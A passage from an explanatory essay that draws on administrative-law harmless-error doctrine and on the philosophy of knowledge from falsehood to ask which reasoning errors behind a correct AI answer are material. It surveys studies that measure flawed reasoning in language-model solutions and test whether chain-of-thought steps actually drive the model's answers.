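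Even so, the second order differed from the first in substance. In 1941 the SEC had relied on a legal ban that did not exist. In 1945 it explained how managers could influence share prices and the division of the new securities, and why it would object even without proof of bad intent. Other managers could learn from this explanation what to avoid, and judges could check whether the law allowed the SEC's objection. The Court also said in 1947 that an agency must state its reasons clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at them.

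### Why the rules differ

*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, points out that courts regularly uphold acts of Congress and lower courts' judgments, but not agency decisions, on grounds that the original decision-maker never gave.

The main reason for the exception is that Congress gives agencies choices to make. An appeal court has the authority to decide what a statute means, and may know the law better than the judge below. But the law may allow several answers to whether managers should profit from shares they bought during a reorganisation, and Congress chose the SEC to pick one. Frankfurter compared this with a jury trial, in which appeal judges cannot make a finding reserved for the jury.

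It also matters whether the reviewer can work out the result independently. Judges could calculate Gowran's tax from the statute and the agreed facts, without knowing the Board's reasoning. They could not work out the SEC's decision this way, because a good argument for the order would show only that the SEC could have made it, not that it would have done so after considering the matter properly.

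This difference seems to matter more than whether the decision-maker is called a court or an agency. The Board of Tax Appeals was formally part of the executive branch in 1937, but the Court still let judges replace the Board's reasoning because the dispute was about law and the facts were agreed.

An agency's reasons also affect what other people do. Black himself called a ruling in a single case "a general advertisement to the trade". If a city refuses to let a café put tables outside because of noise, other cafés will look for quieter sites. If the real problem is a narrow pavement, they have wasted their effort, even though the refusal was right. Lower courts' reasons can mislead people too, but an appeal court that upholds a judgment on other grounds publishes the correct reason in its own decision. It can't supply the correct reason when that reason is a policy that only the agency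 may choose.

### When an agency's mistake makes no difference

Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, three years after the first *Chenery* decision. The Act requires courts reviewing agency decisions to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", also called the harmless-error rule. This rule can conflict with *Chenery* when an agency gave a bad reason but would clearly have made the same decision anyway. The harmless-error rule suggests leaving the decision alone, while *Chenery* suggests sending it back to the agency.

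The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) favoured the harmless-error approach. Woodrow Sanders said that a bazooka explosion in 1944 had later blinded him in one eye, but the Department of Veterans Affairs found no link to his service and refused him benefits. The department's letter explaining what further evidence he needed did not say which evidence he should supply and which the department would look for. An appeals court presumed that such mistakes were harmful unless the department showed otherwise.

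The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that courts should apply the same kind of harmless-error rule to agencies as they do in ordinary civil cases, so the person challenging the decision must usually show that the error did harm. Sanders had pursued his claim for decades and never said what he would have done differently with a better letter. In a second case, the department had failed to tell Patricia Simmons how to prove that her hearing had worsened. The Court sent her case back because it thought this mistake might have mattered. Justice Souter, dissenting, would have left the burden on the department, because the law required it to help veterans with their claims.

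Fourteen years later, in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court insisted on sending the case back to the agency. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, had barred Harry Calcutt from the industry and fined him $125,000. He had headed a Michigan bank and mishandled its loans to a group of family businesses that owed it $38 million. A federal appeals court found that the FDIC had used the wrong test for whether he caused the bank's losses. Under the right test, he was responsible for a $30,000 write-off and only part of another $6.4 million in losses. The bank's investigation and legal costs did not count.

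The appeals court upheld the penalties anyway because it thought the evidence was strong enough. The Supreme Court reversed because the FDIC could choose whether and how severely to punish Calcutt, and it had never considered that choice based on the smaller losses. The Court recognised a narrow exception for cases where the law requires the agency's result, but the law did not require Calcutt's penalties.

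As Nicholas Bagley pointed out on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the Court didn't cite *Chenery* in *Sanders* or mention prejudicial error in *Calcutt*. The results are easier to reconcile than the opinions. Sanders complained about a gap in a letter, and the courts found no other fault in how the department had decided his claim. Calcutt complained about the reasoning that led to his punishment. The Court has not adopted this distinction, though, and some mistakes are hard to classify this way.

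### What the Court decided in 2025

The U.S. Supreme Court considered one of those mistakes in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Companies needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell e-cigarette products. The FDA told them that their marketing plans for discouraging new smokers from taking up the products would be "critical". It then turned down two companies' dessert, candy and fruit flavours without reading their plans. According to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025), the FDA explained that no plan it had reviewed had overcome the known risks of flavoured products.

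The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, ruled against the FDA on several points. It rejected the claim that any errors were harmless and read *Calcutt* as allowing an exception to remand only when the law required the agency to take the same action.

The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. It found that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on scientific evidence, on comparisons between flavours or on types of device. On the remaining issue, the FDA no longer denied that ignoring the marketing plans was an error. It argued that the error was harmless because the agency had later read nearly identical plans from other companies and turned those companies down too.

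On this issue, the Court settled only that the Fifth Circuit had read *Calcutt* too broadly. Courts can also let a decision stand when it is based on many findings, only one of which is unsound, and the mistake clearly affected neither the procedure nor the substance of the decision. The Court took this exception from a 1964 case and said there might be others. It also thought the best reading of the 1946 Act was that courts should adapt the civil harmless-error rule to agency cases rather than apply it unchanged.

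The Court did not explain how to adapt it. The FDA argued that challengers should have to prove that an error had a "substantial bearing" on the decision, but the Court thought the FDA might be reading *Sanders* too broadly. It quoted Judge Henry Friendly's view that courts should generally send a case back even when there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by different reasoning. It also noted that the FDA had cited no earlier Supreme Court case in which an agency's later decision had made a legal mistake harmless, but it did not rule out that argument. At the FDA's request, it left the Fifth Circuit to decide whether ignoring the plans had been harmless.

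The FDA's later refusals are better evidence of what it would have done than a judge's guess. But they are not entirely independent evidence, because the FDA already had its earlier refusals to defend when it issued the later ones. In the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the FDA had considered another company's proposed sales restrictions and found them inadequate, which fits its claim that reading the earlier plans would have changed nothing.

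The Fifth Circuit overturned that refusal too, this time because the FDA had turned its reason for refusing individual applications into a rule for the whole industry without first proposing the rule and inviting comments. The FDA had required evidence that flavoured products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did, and it had applied this standard in more than a million refusals.

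### Reviewing a result or a judgment

A grader who finds a mistake behind a right answer can face the same choice as these courts. In the pen problem, the grader can work out the answer independently and accept it however the model reached it, as the Court did with Gowran's tax bill.

Suppose a company asks a model which of three employees to promote. The model picks Ana because it misreads her sales figures as the highest. Her manager may know of other good reasons to promote her, such as her skill at training new staff, but the model never weighed those reasons against the other candidates' strengths. It might have picked someone else if it had read the figures correctly. The manager can still promote Ana, but has little reason to trust the model with the next promotion.

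The type of task doesn't always decide which approach fits, since a teacher may set even the pen problem as a test of careful reading. Before deciding how much a mistake matters, a grader therefore has to establish whether they are reviewing the result or the model's exercise of judgment.

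## Which reasoning errors are material

Graders have to separate the errors that matter from those that don't, whether they are reviewing a result or a judgment. Philosophers have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s, asking whether someone can know a conclusion they reached from a false premise.

### The speaker who miscounts his audience

Ted Warfield published an influential example in 2005, which Rodrigues retells in *Revisiting knowledge from Falsehood* (2017). Before giving a talk, a speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52, because one person changed seats and he counted that person twice. His premise is false, yet many philosophers think he knows that he has enough handouts.

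People outside philosophy seem to agree. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri gives the example of a fan who thinks an actress's green dress is blue and infers that it isn't red. In an experiment on similar cases, he found that people attributed knowledge of the conclusion even though they judged the premise false and unknown.

This conflicts with the traditional view that inference gives knowledge only when the premises are themselves known, and therefore true. Gettier cases, in which someone has a good reason for a true belief but is right only by luck, seem to support the traditional view. For example, a man sees a toy dog in the yard, takes it for a real one, and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. There is one, but it's a squirrel he can't see. His conclusion is reasonable and true, but it isn't knowledge.

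An early remedy was to deny that a belief is knowledge if the person inferred it from a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls this the "no false lemmas" condition. It correctly rules out the toy dog case, but it doesn't rule out some other lucky beliefs. Suppose James looks at a field and sees a robot dog that nobody could distinguish from a real one by sight, while a real dog stands nearby, hidden from view. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true by luck, but he trusted his eyes and inferred nothing from a false premise. The condition is also too strict if Warfield's speaker does know that he has enough handouts.

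A grader who rejects every solution with a false premise, and no others, will wrongly reject the speaker's reasoning and wrongly accept a lucky guess that states no premises.

### A weaker belief that is true

One reply to Warfield is that the speaker's knowledge doesn't come from the false count. The speaker also has good reason to believe roughly 50 people are in the room, which is enough to support his conclusion.

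Montminy's *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* (2014) defends this reply using another of Warfield's examples. A man's watch reads 2:58 when the time is actually 2:56, and he concludes from it that he isn't late for a 7 o'clock meeting. Montminy argues that the man knows he isn't late because he would also readily accept that it is about 3 o'clock, which he knows. His false belief about the exact time is harmless because he would still know his conclusion if he gave that belief up.

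A false premise is also harmless when a good independent reason supports the same conclusion. Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford, because he has strong evidence that Nogot owns one and equally strong evidence that Havit does. Nogot is only pretending, but Havit really owns a Ford. Smith can drop the belief about Nogot and still have strong evidence for his conclusion. The same is true of a maths solution that reaches its answer by two separate derivations, only one of which is flawed.

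Warfield had objected that this reply makes knowledge too easy, because the man who sees the toy dog could also rely on the weaker truth that there is a dog or a squirrel in the yard. Montminy answers that the weaker belief has to be known as well as true, and the man has no reason to believe anything about a squirrel.

Montminy's reply depends on what the person knows about likely errors. Suppose the watch sets itself by radio signals from an atomic clock. An owner who knows that such a watch is still nearly right when it isn't exact can learn that 2:58 is wrong and reasonably think it is about 3. An owner who has no idea what happens when the signal fails would have no good reason to think that. Montminy concludes that the second owner didn't know he was on time, although he read the same watch and reached the same true conclusion.

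The pen problem also has a weaker truth that is enough for the answer, because a class of 40 needs 4 packs whether a pack holds 10, 11, 12 or 13 pens. But someone who misreads a number can be off by any amount, while someone who miscounts an audience is usually off by only a person or two. A model that reads 12 as 21 would answer 2 packs instead of 4. A grader who knows only that the model misread the pack size has no reason to expect its reading to be close.

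Branden Fitelson showed that philosophers must state the fallback test carefully. He imagines a man who trusts his watch to the minute and a clock tower to within two minutes. A passing truck hides the tower, so a minute later he reads his slightly slow watch instead and correctly concludes that he has plenty of time. If he had held only the weaker belief that it was 2:56, give or take two minutes, he would have formed it by reading the tower clock, which had stopped. Montminy accepts that the man would have lacked knowledge in that case, but replies that what matters is the evidence he actually has.

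In 2008, Peter Klein argued instead that a false belief can be useful rather than merely harmless, because it can produce knowledge. To do so, the false belief must imply a true claim that supports the conclusion, and the person's original evidence must also support that true claim. The person doesn't need to have thought of the true claim.

Rodrigues objects that the speaker reasons from 53 people, not from "fewer than 60", and that his inference can't depend on a claim he didn't use. If the speaker did believe the weaker claim, the false one would be harmless. Rodrigues concludes that people in such cases either don't know the conclusion or know it in some way other than by inferring it from the falsehood. Luzzi defends Warfield's examples against Montminy in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood* (2019) and argues that the critics' position also has significant drawbacks.

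Klein and Montminy both look for a true claim, close to the false premise, that supports the conclusion given the evidence the person had. A grader can look for such a claim in a written solution without settling where the person's knowledge comes from, but can't easily tell whether the model would have used that claim in place of the false premise.

### Six routes from bad reasoning to a right answer

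Errors in real model solutions vary more than the philosophers' examples. Mang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with outcome rewards, collected four of its solutions to each of 170 maths problems, and had four people with advanced mathematical training check the reasoning. The annotators sorted the solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
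|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, but the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused working, with no justification | 21 |
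| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest possible triangle happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Misreading the pack size would count as outcome irrelevance, because Mang and colleagues include errors that rounding absorbs.

The types explain how each solution reached the right answer, but they don't rank the errors by seriousness. The most common type of error is often easy to repair. A solution that divides by x needs only one more line to cover the case where x is zero. Crossing out sixes to simplify a fraction can't be repaired this way, because it isn't a valid method. On 36/64 it gives 3/4 instead of 9/16.

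A single solution can contain several types of error. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed attempts, it wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It then checked the equation only for n = 1 and declared the pair to be the only solution. It also calculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n. Mang and colleagues class this error as irrelevant to the outcome, although the model would have had to reject its correct answer if it had used that result in the rest of its work.

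A useful example for judging materiality is a geometry problem that two models answered correctly. The problem repeats three steps six times: reflect a point in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

The model trained on outcome rewards worked backwards but counted each part of a move as a whole move, so it undid two moves instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct by luck, because any two of these moves return a point to where it was, and undoing two therefore gives the same result as undoing six. The model's reasoning did not identify this pattern. If the question had asked for the point's position one move before the end, the same method would have given (7, −1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

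The other model, which Mang and colleagues trained on rubric rewards, proved that two moves cancel out and used this to find the starting point. While checking its answer, it wrote (7, 1) at one stage instead of (7, 3). Both solutions contain a false statement, but only this one gives a good argument for the answer.

### What the error does in the argument

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in a way that captures this difference. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right final answer, and 24 of those contained an error.

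They counted as an error any false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the model's own earlier reasoning, even if the model later corrected it. They didn't count approaches that the model tried and abandoned, or plausible claims that it failed to justify. They then grouped the 24 errors by the part each played in the solution.

Eight errors were in an exploratory passage, or the model corrected them before reaching its conclusion. In a quantum information problem, for example, a model wrote that a quantity called the Choi rank was one. Several steps later it calculated that the rank was d, and it reached the correct result.

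Seven errors were side claims that the answer didn't need. For example, one model had to find the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab of material. The model described the transmitted wave's phase incorrectly, but the question asked only about the amplitude.

Another seven were numerical or algebraic errors that left the requested answer unchanged. In one calculation, the model introduced the same extra factor in two places. The factor was either 1 or −1, so its two appearances multiplied to 1 and the error canceled out.

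Only two errors broke the argument for the answer. One was in the solution to a question about a mathematical model of a violin, which asked what changes when a player fits a mute to the bridge. Part of the task was to say whether the last item in the group (μ, a₂, f₂), the resonance frequency f₂, goes up or down. The AI model correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was that a₂, an amplitude, decreases. The mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency, but the solution never argued for that.

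The other failure came in a problem about extra dimensions of space. In such theories, vibrations in those dimensions correspond to particles, and numbers called eigenvalues determine the particles' masses. The task was to count the eigenvalues below 14 for one kind of particle, spin-2 Kaluza–Klein modes.

The model used a symmetry argument to conclude that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice, and then used an incorrect frequency. It counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The symmetry argument was wrong because the two eigenvalues in that pair differ slightly, at about 11.79 and 11.85. Three was still the correct answer because both are below the limit of 14. If the limit had been 11.8, the correct answer would have been two, which the model could not have reached by counting zero and adding equal pairs.

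This example is close to the boundary between the groups, because the answer also had enough margin to stay correct despite the error. The pen solution probably belongs with the numerical errors that left the answer unchanged, since its method is sound apart from the pack size. In the Kaluza–Klein problem, the model counted two eigenvalues because of the faulty inference.

The grouping involves some judgment. Annotators in a pilot study disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. The people setting the labels also knew the right answers, which could have made them less likely to notice subtle errors in solutions with correct answers.

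### How common these errors are

The rate of material errors depends heavily on how "material" is defined, even within one set of solutions. Yeadon and colleagues report 24 errors among 154 correct answers, a rate of 15.6 per cent. Leaving out the repaired and exploratory errors reduces the rate to 10.4 per cent, and leaving out the side claims as well reduces it to 5.8 per cent. Counting only the two failures of the argument gives 1.3 per cent.

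Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher rate of flawed reasoning in *Right Is Not Enough*. They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models answered 117 of the 146 correctly (80.1 per cent), but mathematics graduate students found both the answer and the reasoning sound in only 58 of the 146 (39.7 per cent). About half of the correct answers therefore had flawed reasoning.

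| Study | What counts as flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | The argument for the answer fails | 1.3% of correct answers |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement | 15.6% of correct answers |
| Mang and colleagues, small model | An error, logical flaw or imprecise point | 37.7% of correct answers |
| Guo and colleagues | Any step that doesn't follow, including gaps and guesses | 50.4% of correct answers |
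| Mang and colleagues, four leading models | As for the small model, on 32 selected questions | 13.8% to 48% of correct answers |

One reason for the gap is that Guo and colleagues grade more strictly than Yeadon and colleagues. Guo and colleagues call a solution sound only if every step follows logically from the problem and the earlier steps. They count unjustified conclusions as errors, and guessing was the main fault in 34.1 per cent of the flawed solutions in their full collection, which also includes proofs. Yeadon and colleagues wouldn't mark a solution as flawed just because its correct answer was a guess and it left out the proof.

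The studies also used different kinds of problems. In an olympiad question, finding the answer can be much easier than proving that it's the only one. The models that Guo and colleagues tested gave 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, none with sound reasoning. On the Chinese olympiad's preliminary contest, 53.8 per cent of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues removed multiple-choice and recall-only questions, which made correct guesses less likely.

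Yeadon and colleagues also used newer and stronger models. Neither team graded the other's solutions, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from differences in the definition or the problems.

The choice of questions matters most for Mang and colleagues' figures on leading models. They chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then asked four of the best models in September 2025 to answer each question once. Human graders found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

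The researchers picked questions that had already produced flawed solutions, so more flawed solutions than usual were likely. In one question, four points lie on a line, and all four models overlooked some of their possible orders. The figures show that stronger models can make such mistakes too, but not how often they do so on ordinary maths problems. The rate for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so brief that graders sometimes struggled to judge them.

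Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a different definition in *Beg to Differ*, testing whether a trace supports the model's stated answer. They removed the final answer from each trace and had another model choose the multiple-choice option that the reasoning pointed to. The mismatch rate, counting right and wrong answers together, ranged from 0.9 per cent for one model in English to 13.3 per cent for another in Korean. This test doesn't detect a false premise if the reasoning that follows from it supports the answer. The pen solution would therefore pass, because packs of 11 would mean buying 4.

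### Four ways to define a material error

The simplest definition counts any false statement as material. Under it, the pen solution fails because packs don't hold 11 pens. This rule is easy to apply, and Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step partly to avoid a less reliable judgment about which error mattered most. But the rule also rejects the geometry solution that proved its answer and then made a slip while checking it, and it accepts a bare answer with no working.

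Under a narrower definition, a false step is material only if the written argument needs it. The grader crosses out the step and checks whether the rest still leads to the answer, much as Montminy asks what someone would know without the false belief. The slip in the final check is then immaterial, as are side claims and mistakes that the model repaired. The misread pack size is still material, because without it the model has nothing to divide 40 by. The speaker's miscount is also material, because it's the only thing he says about the size of the audience.

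That verdict seems harsh if the speaker knows he has enough handouts. A more lenient definition excuses a false step, even a needed one, if a true step can replace it. If the grader corrects 11 to 12, the model's method still gives 4 packs. The pen error is therefore immaterial for 40 pupils, and so is the miscount.

The replacement rule needs a limit, because a grader who can rewrite freely can justify any right answer. For example, a grader could replace crossing out the sixes in 16/64 with dividing both numbers by 16, and give the model credit for an argument it never made. A reasonable limit is to correct one false step using the information in the question, and then follow the rest of the solution as written.

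With that limit, the geometry solution that confused parts of a move with whole moves still fails. Once the grader corrects the confusion, the working goes back only two moves, with no explanation of why that is far enough. The violin solution fails too. The grader can replace the amplitude with the frequency, but the solution gives no reason for the frequency to fall.

Under the remaining definition, an error is material if the method would fail on variant problems. This resembles a condition on knowledge that philosophers call safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes safety as requiring that a belief be true in all nearby possible situations where the person holds it. The variant test extends this idea to the other answers the same method would produce. The misread pack size is material under this test because it leads to the wrong answer for a class of 45.

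The result depends on which variants the grader chooses. For classes of 20 to 40 pupils, dividing by 11 gives the wrong number of packs for 5 of the 21 possible sizes. For classes of 41 to 60, it gives the wrong number for 9 of the 20. A speaker with 100 handouts who always counts one person too many will wrongly think he is short only when the audience is exactly 100.

Philosophers have the same difficulty deciding which situations are nearby. In an example by Juan Comesaña, Judy gives guests correct directions to a Halloween party, but the party will move if she sees Michael. One guest almost came in a realistic Michael costume and so could easily have ended up with wrong directions. Comesaña thinks the guest still knows where the party is, which would make safety too strict. A defender of safety can reply that the costume scenario isn't near enough to count.

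Graders also have to decide what stays the same between variants. If they apply the written solution to 45 pupils, they keep the misread pack size and get the wrong answer. If they have the model solve the new problem, it may use the correct pack size.

The table applies each definition to four of the examples.

| Example | Any false statement | Needed by the argument | No true replacement | Fails on variants |
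|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packs of 12 misread as 11, 40 pupils | Material | Material | Not material | Material, for example with 45 pupils |
| 52 listeners counted as 53, 100 handouts | Material | Material | Not material | Only with exactly 100 listeners |
| Parts of a move counted as whole moves | Material | Material | Material | Material |
| Slip while checking a proved answer | Material | Not material | Not material | Not material |

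The pen problem is difficult because the replacement rule and the variant test give different results for it. The replacement rule suits the teacher buying the pens, while an examiner measuring ability is better served by the variant test.

All four definitions apply to the argument as the model wrote it, so they can't show whether the model actually used the false step to reach its answer.

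## Testing whether a false step carried the answer

A developer can test whether a model's answer depended on a false step by changing that line of the trace, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. Lawyers call this a "but for" test, because it asks whether the result would have been the same but for the error. An appeal court can't send the same jurors back to decide a case again without the tainted evidence, but rerunning a model comes close to that.

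The test can apply to the written argument or to the model. An answer depends logically on a false step if the argument fails without that step, and causally if changing the step would change the model's answer. Mapping premises and replacing a false premise both test the argument, while the other methods in the table test the model.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester does | What comes out | Main weakness |
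|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the premises | The question and the written steps | Links each step to the earlier steps it uses | A chart of whether the answer rests on the false step | A missed link hides the dependence |
| Replace the premise | The true premise as well | Corrects the false step and reworks the rest | Whether the same method still gives the answer | The tester may repair too much |
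| Delete the step | A model to query | Removes the step and asks for the answer again | Whether the answer changes | Other steps may contain the same information |
| Regenerate from the step | A model that can continue a partial trace | Has the model rewrite the rest many times, with and without the step | How far the spread of answers shifts | The model may make the same claim later |
| Corrupt the step | A model that can continue a partial trace | Alters the step, cuts off the rest and has the model continue | Whether the model ignores, corrects or follows the error | Planted errors may differ from real ones |

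### Following the error through the argument

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it, and then check the step against those premises alone. A program follows the links to find steps that are valid in themselves but rest on a wrong premise, which the researchers call accumulation errors. In the pen solution, the division uses the line about packs of 11 and the answer uses the division, so the answer of 4 packs would count as an accumulation error even though it is right.

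GPT-4o, one of the models tested, found 94 per cent of the premises in solutions to grade-school problems. When the final answer was wrong, it recognised 13 per cent of the accumulation errors if it saw everything written so far, and 45 per cent if it saw only the premises it had identified, so it still missed more than half. A map can also overstate dependence. If a solution derives its answer twice, a link to the flawed derivation doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

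Replacing 11 with 12 in the pen solution leaves the answer at 4 but doesn't show what the model would have done with the right number. A tester can find out by putting the corrected line into the trace and having the model continue from there.

When the original answer was right, correcting the false number shows whether the error affected the answer, but it may not show whether the model used the line. If the tester changes 11 to 12 and the model still answers 4, it may have ignored the line, or it may have divided 40 by 12 and rounded up. Changing 11 to 7 separates these possibilities, because 40/7 is 5.71 and a model that uses the line will answer 6.

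### Deleting or rewriting a step

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and asking for the answer again. On grade-school maths, 8.8 per cent of deletions changed GPT-5.4's answer and 4.8 per cent changed Claude Opus 4.6's. Both models' raw traces are private, so the deleted sentences must have come from the reasoning in their visible replies.

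Such low figures don't prove that the written reasoning was unused. A model may be able to solve an easy problem again from the question, and the deleted information may appear elsewhere. Deleting the line that gives the pack size as 11, for example, leaves the next line, which still divides by 11. A deletion test can also miss steps that matter together but are rarely indispensable alone. Kimi-K2.5 got 96 per cent of the maths questions right when it wrote out its steps and 2 per cent when it had to answer at once, yet deleting a step changed its answer only 1.4 per cent of the time.

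Basu and Chakraborty considered the objection that a model might have several independent routes to its answer. They argue that with k routes, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, deletions changed its answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes. But their inequality sets a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two complete routes would be enough to reduce the rate to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

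The highest figures also need caution. For OpenAI's o4-mini, deletions changed the verdict on a review 88 per cent of the time, and a single sentence of reasoning led back to the original verdict only 1.6 per cent of the time. Guessing between positive and negative would do so about half the time, so many of the edited prompts probably produced no usable answer.

Testing whether one step is enough by itself can also mislead when a step already states the answer, because any selection of steps that includes it will look sufficient. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) addresses this by identifying such steps.

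Regenerating the trace avoids the problem of leftover lines, because the model rewrites everything after the tested sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a small DeepSeek model do this 100 times with each sentence in place and 100 times without it. They then compared the answers, using only replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. They define a sentence's importance as

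D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

where S is the original sentence, T is its replacement, p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution after a replacement with a different meaning. This score, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each would make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. The model's chance of success fell while it pursued 20, then rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where it began converting the number to decimal. Stopping the model there and asking for an answer would not have revealed that sentence's influence, because the calculation that produced 19 came later. Across 20 traces, sentences that set or reconsidered a plan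 had more influence than sentences that did calculations.

A model can also repeat a deleted claim later in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore proposes removing the claim each time it reappears and measuring the effect only in traces where it never appears.

Regeneration can also show whether an error was a one-off. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restarted a small model's failed solutions from the last valid step. More than 20 per cent of these solutions reached the right answer in at least one new attempt. A tester could restart the pen solution the same way and count how often the model misreads the pack size.

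### How often models follow a planted error

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disrupted the traces of nine open reasoning models with faulty steps, invented facts, random characters and other changes. The models usually recovered, especially the larger ones, although recovery could more than triple the length of the trace. A model that recovers may simply have gone back to the question. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a version of the test that hides the question, which leaves the model with only the corrupted trace.

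*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what models do with a planted error. Its main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. Jia and Mu took 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and altered one step of its reasoning a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They then removed the steps after the altered one and had the model continue from there. In arithmetic problems they changed a number or an operation. In other problems they added or altered text, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option.

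The 21,238 continuations had three kinds of outcome. Suppose the researchers take a step in which someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8, and change it to 7 more and 12. The model may ignore the change and answer 8, correct it by pointing out that the number in the problem is 3, or follow it and answer 12. Jia and Mu repeated the test on small models from Meta (Llama) and DeepSeek.

| Type of problem | Gemma ignored | Gemma corrected | Gemma followed | Llama followed | DeepSeek followed |
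|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed the error more often on tests where its original accuracy was lower. Jia and Mu treat DeepSeek's low figure for general knowledge as an exception, but DeepSeek answered a larger share of the original knowledge questions correctly (52.4 per cent) than of the arithmetic ones (38.5 per cent). All three models fit the pattern if we rank the tests by each model's own accuracy.

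The distinction between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable. An AI judge sorted most of the continuations that reached the right answer, and the share it counted as ignored ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. The "followed" figures are more stable because they depend on a wrong final answer, but human annotators found fewer such cases in a random sample. They counted 24 per cent of the hard-reasoning continuations as followed, compared with 44 per cent under the original labels. Their figures were 15 per cent for general knowledge and zero for arithmetic, so the three categories stayed in the same order.

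The arithmetic problems were easier, but they also had a different kind of corruption. To separate the effects of difficulty and corruption type, Jia and Mu tried changed numbers and misleading text on easy arithmetic and a hard arithmetic task, and measured how often Gemma followed the corruption.

| | Easy arithmetic | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

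The rate rises with difficulty in both rows, by 60.6 points for changed numbers and 12.1 points for misleading text. Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8 per cent. The type of corruption still changed the rate by 45.9 points on hard arithmetic. On two other hard tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, Gemma followed changed numbers slightly less often than misleading text. A changed number seems to do the most damage when the task is a long calculation that uses it.

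The clearest evidence that difficulty affects how often a model follows an error comes from within the general-knowledge test, where all questions have four options and the same kinds of corruption. Gemma followed the error in 7.5 per cent of cases on high-school psychology, where it was 93 per cent accurate, and in 52.2 per cent on college mathematics, where it was 36 per cent accurate.

These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu did not test any with 70 billion or more. The errors were also artificial, and models may treat their own mistakes differently. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4o classified 87 per cent of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors, but only 65 per cent in solutions where a model had made the errors itself. If real errors are harder to detect, models may follow them more often than planted ones.

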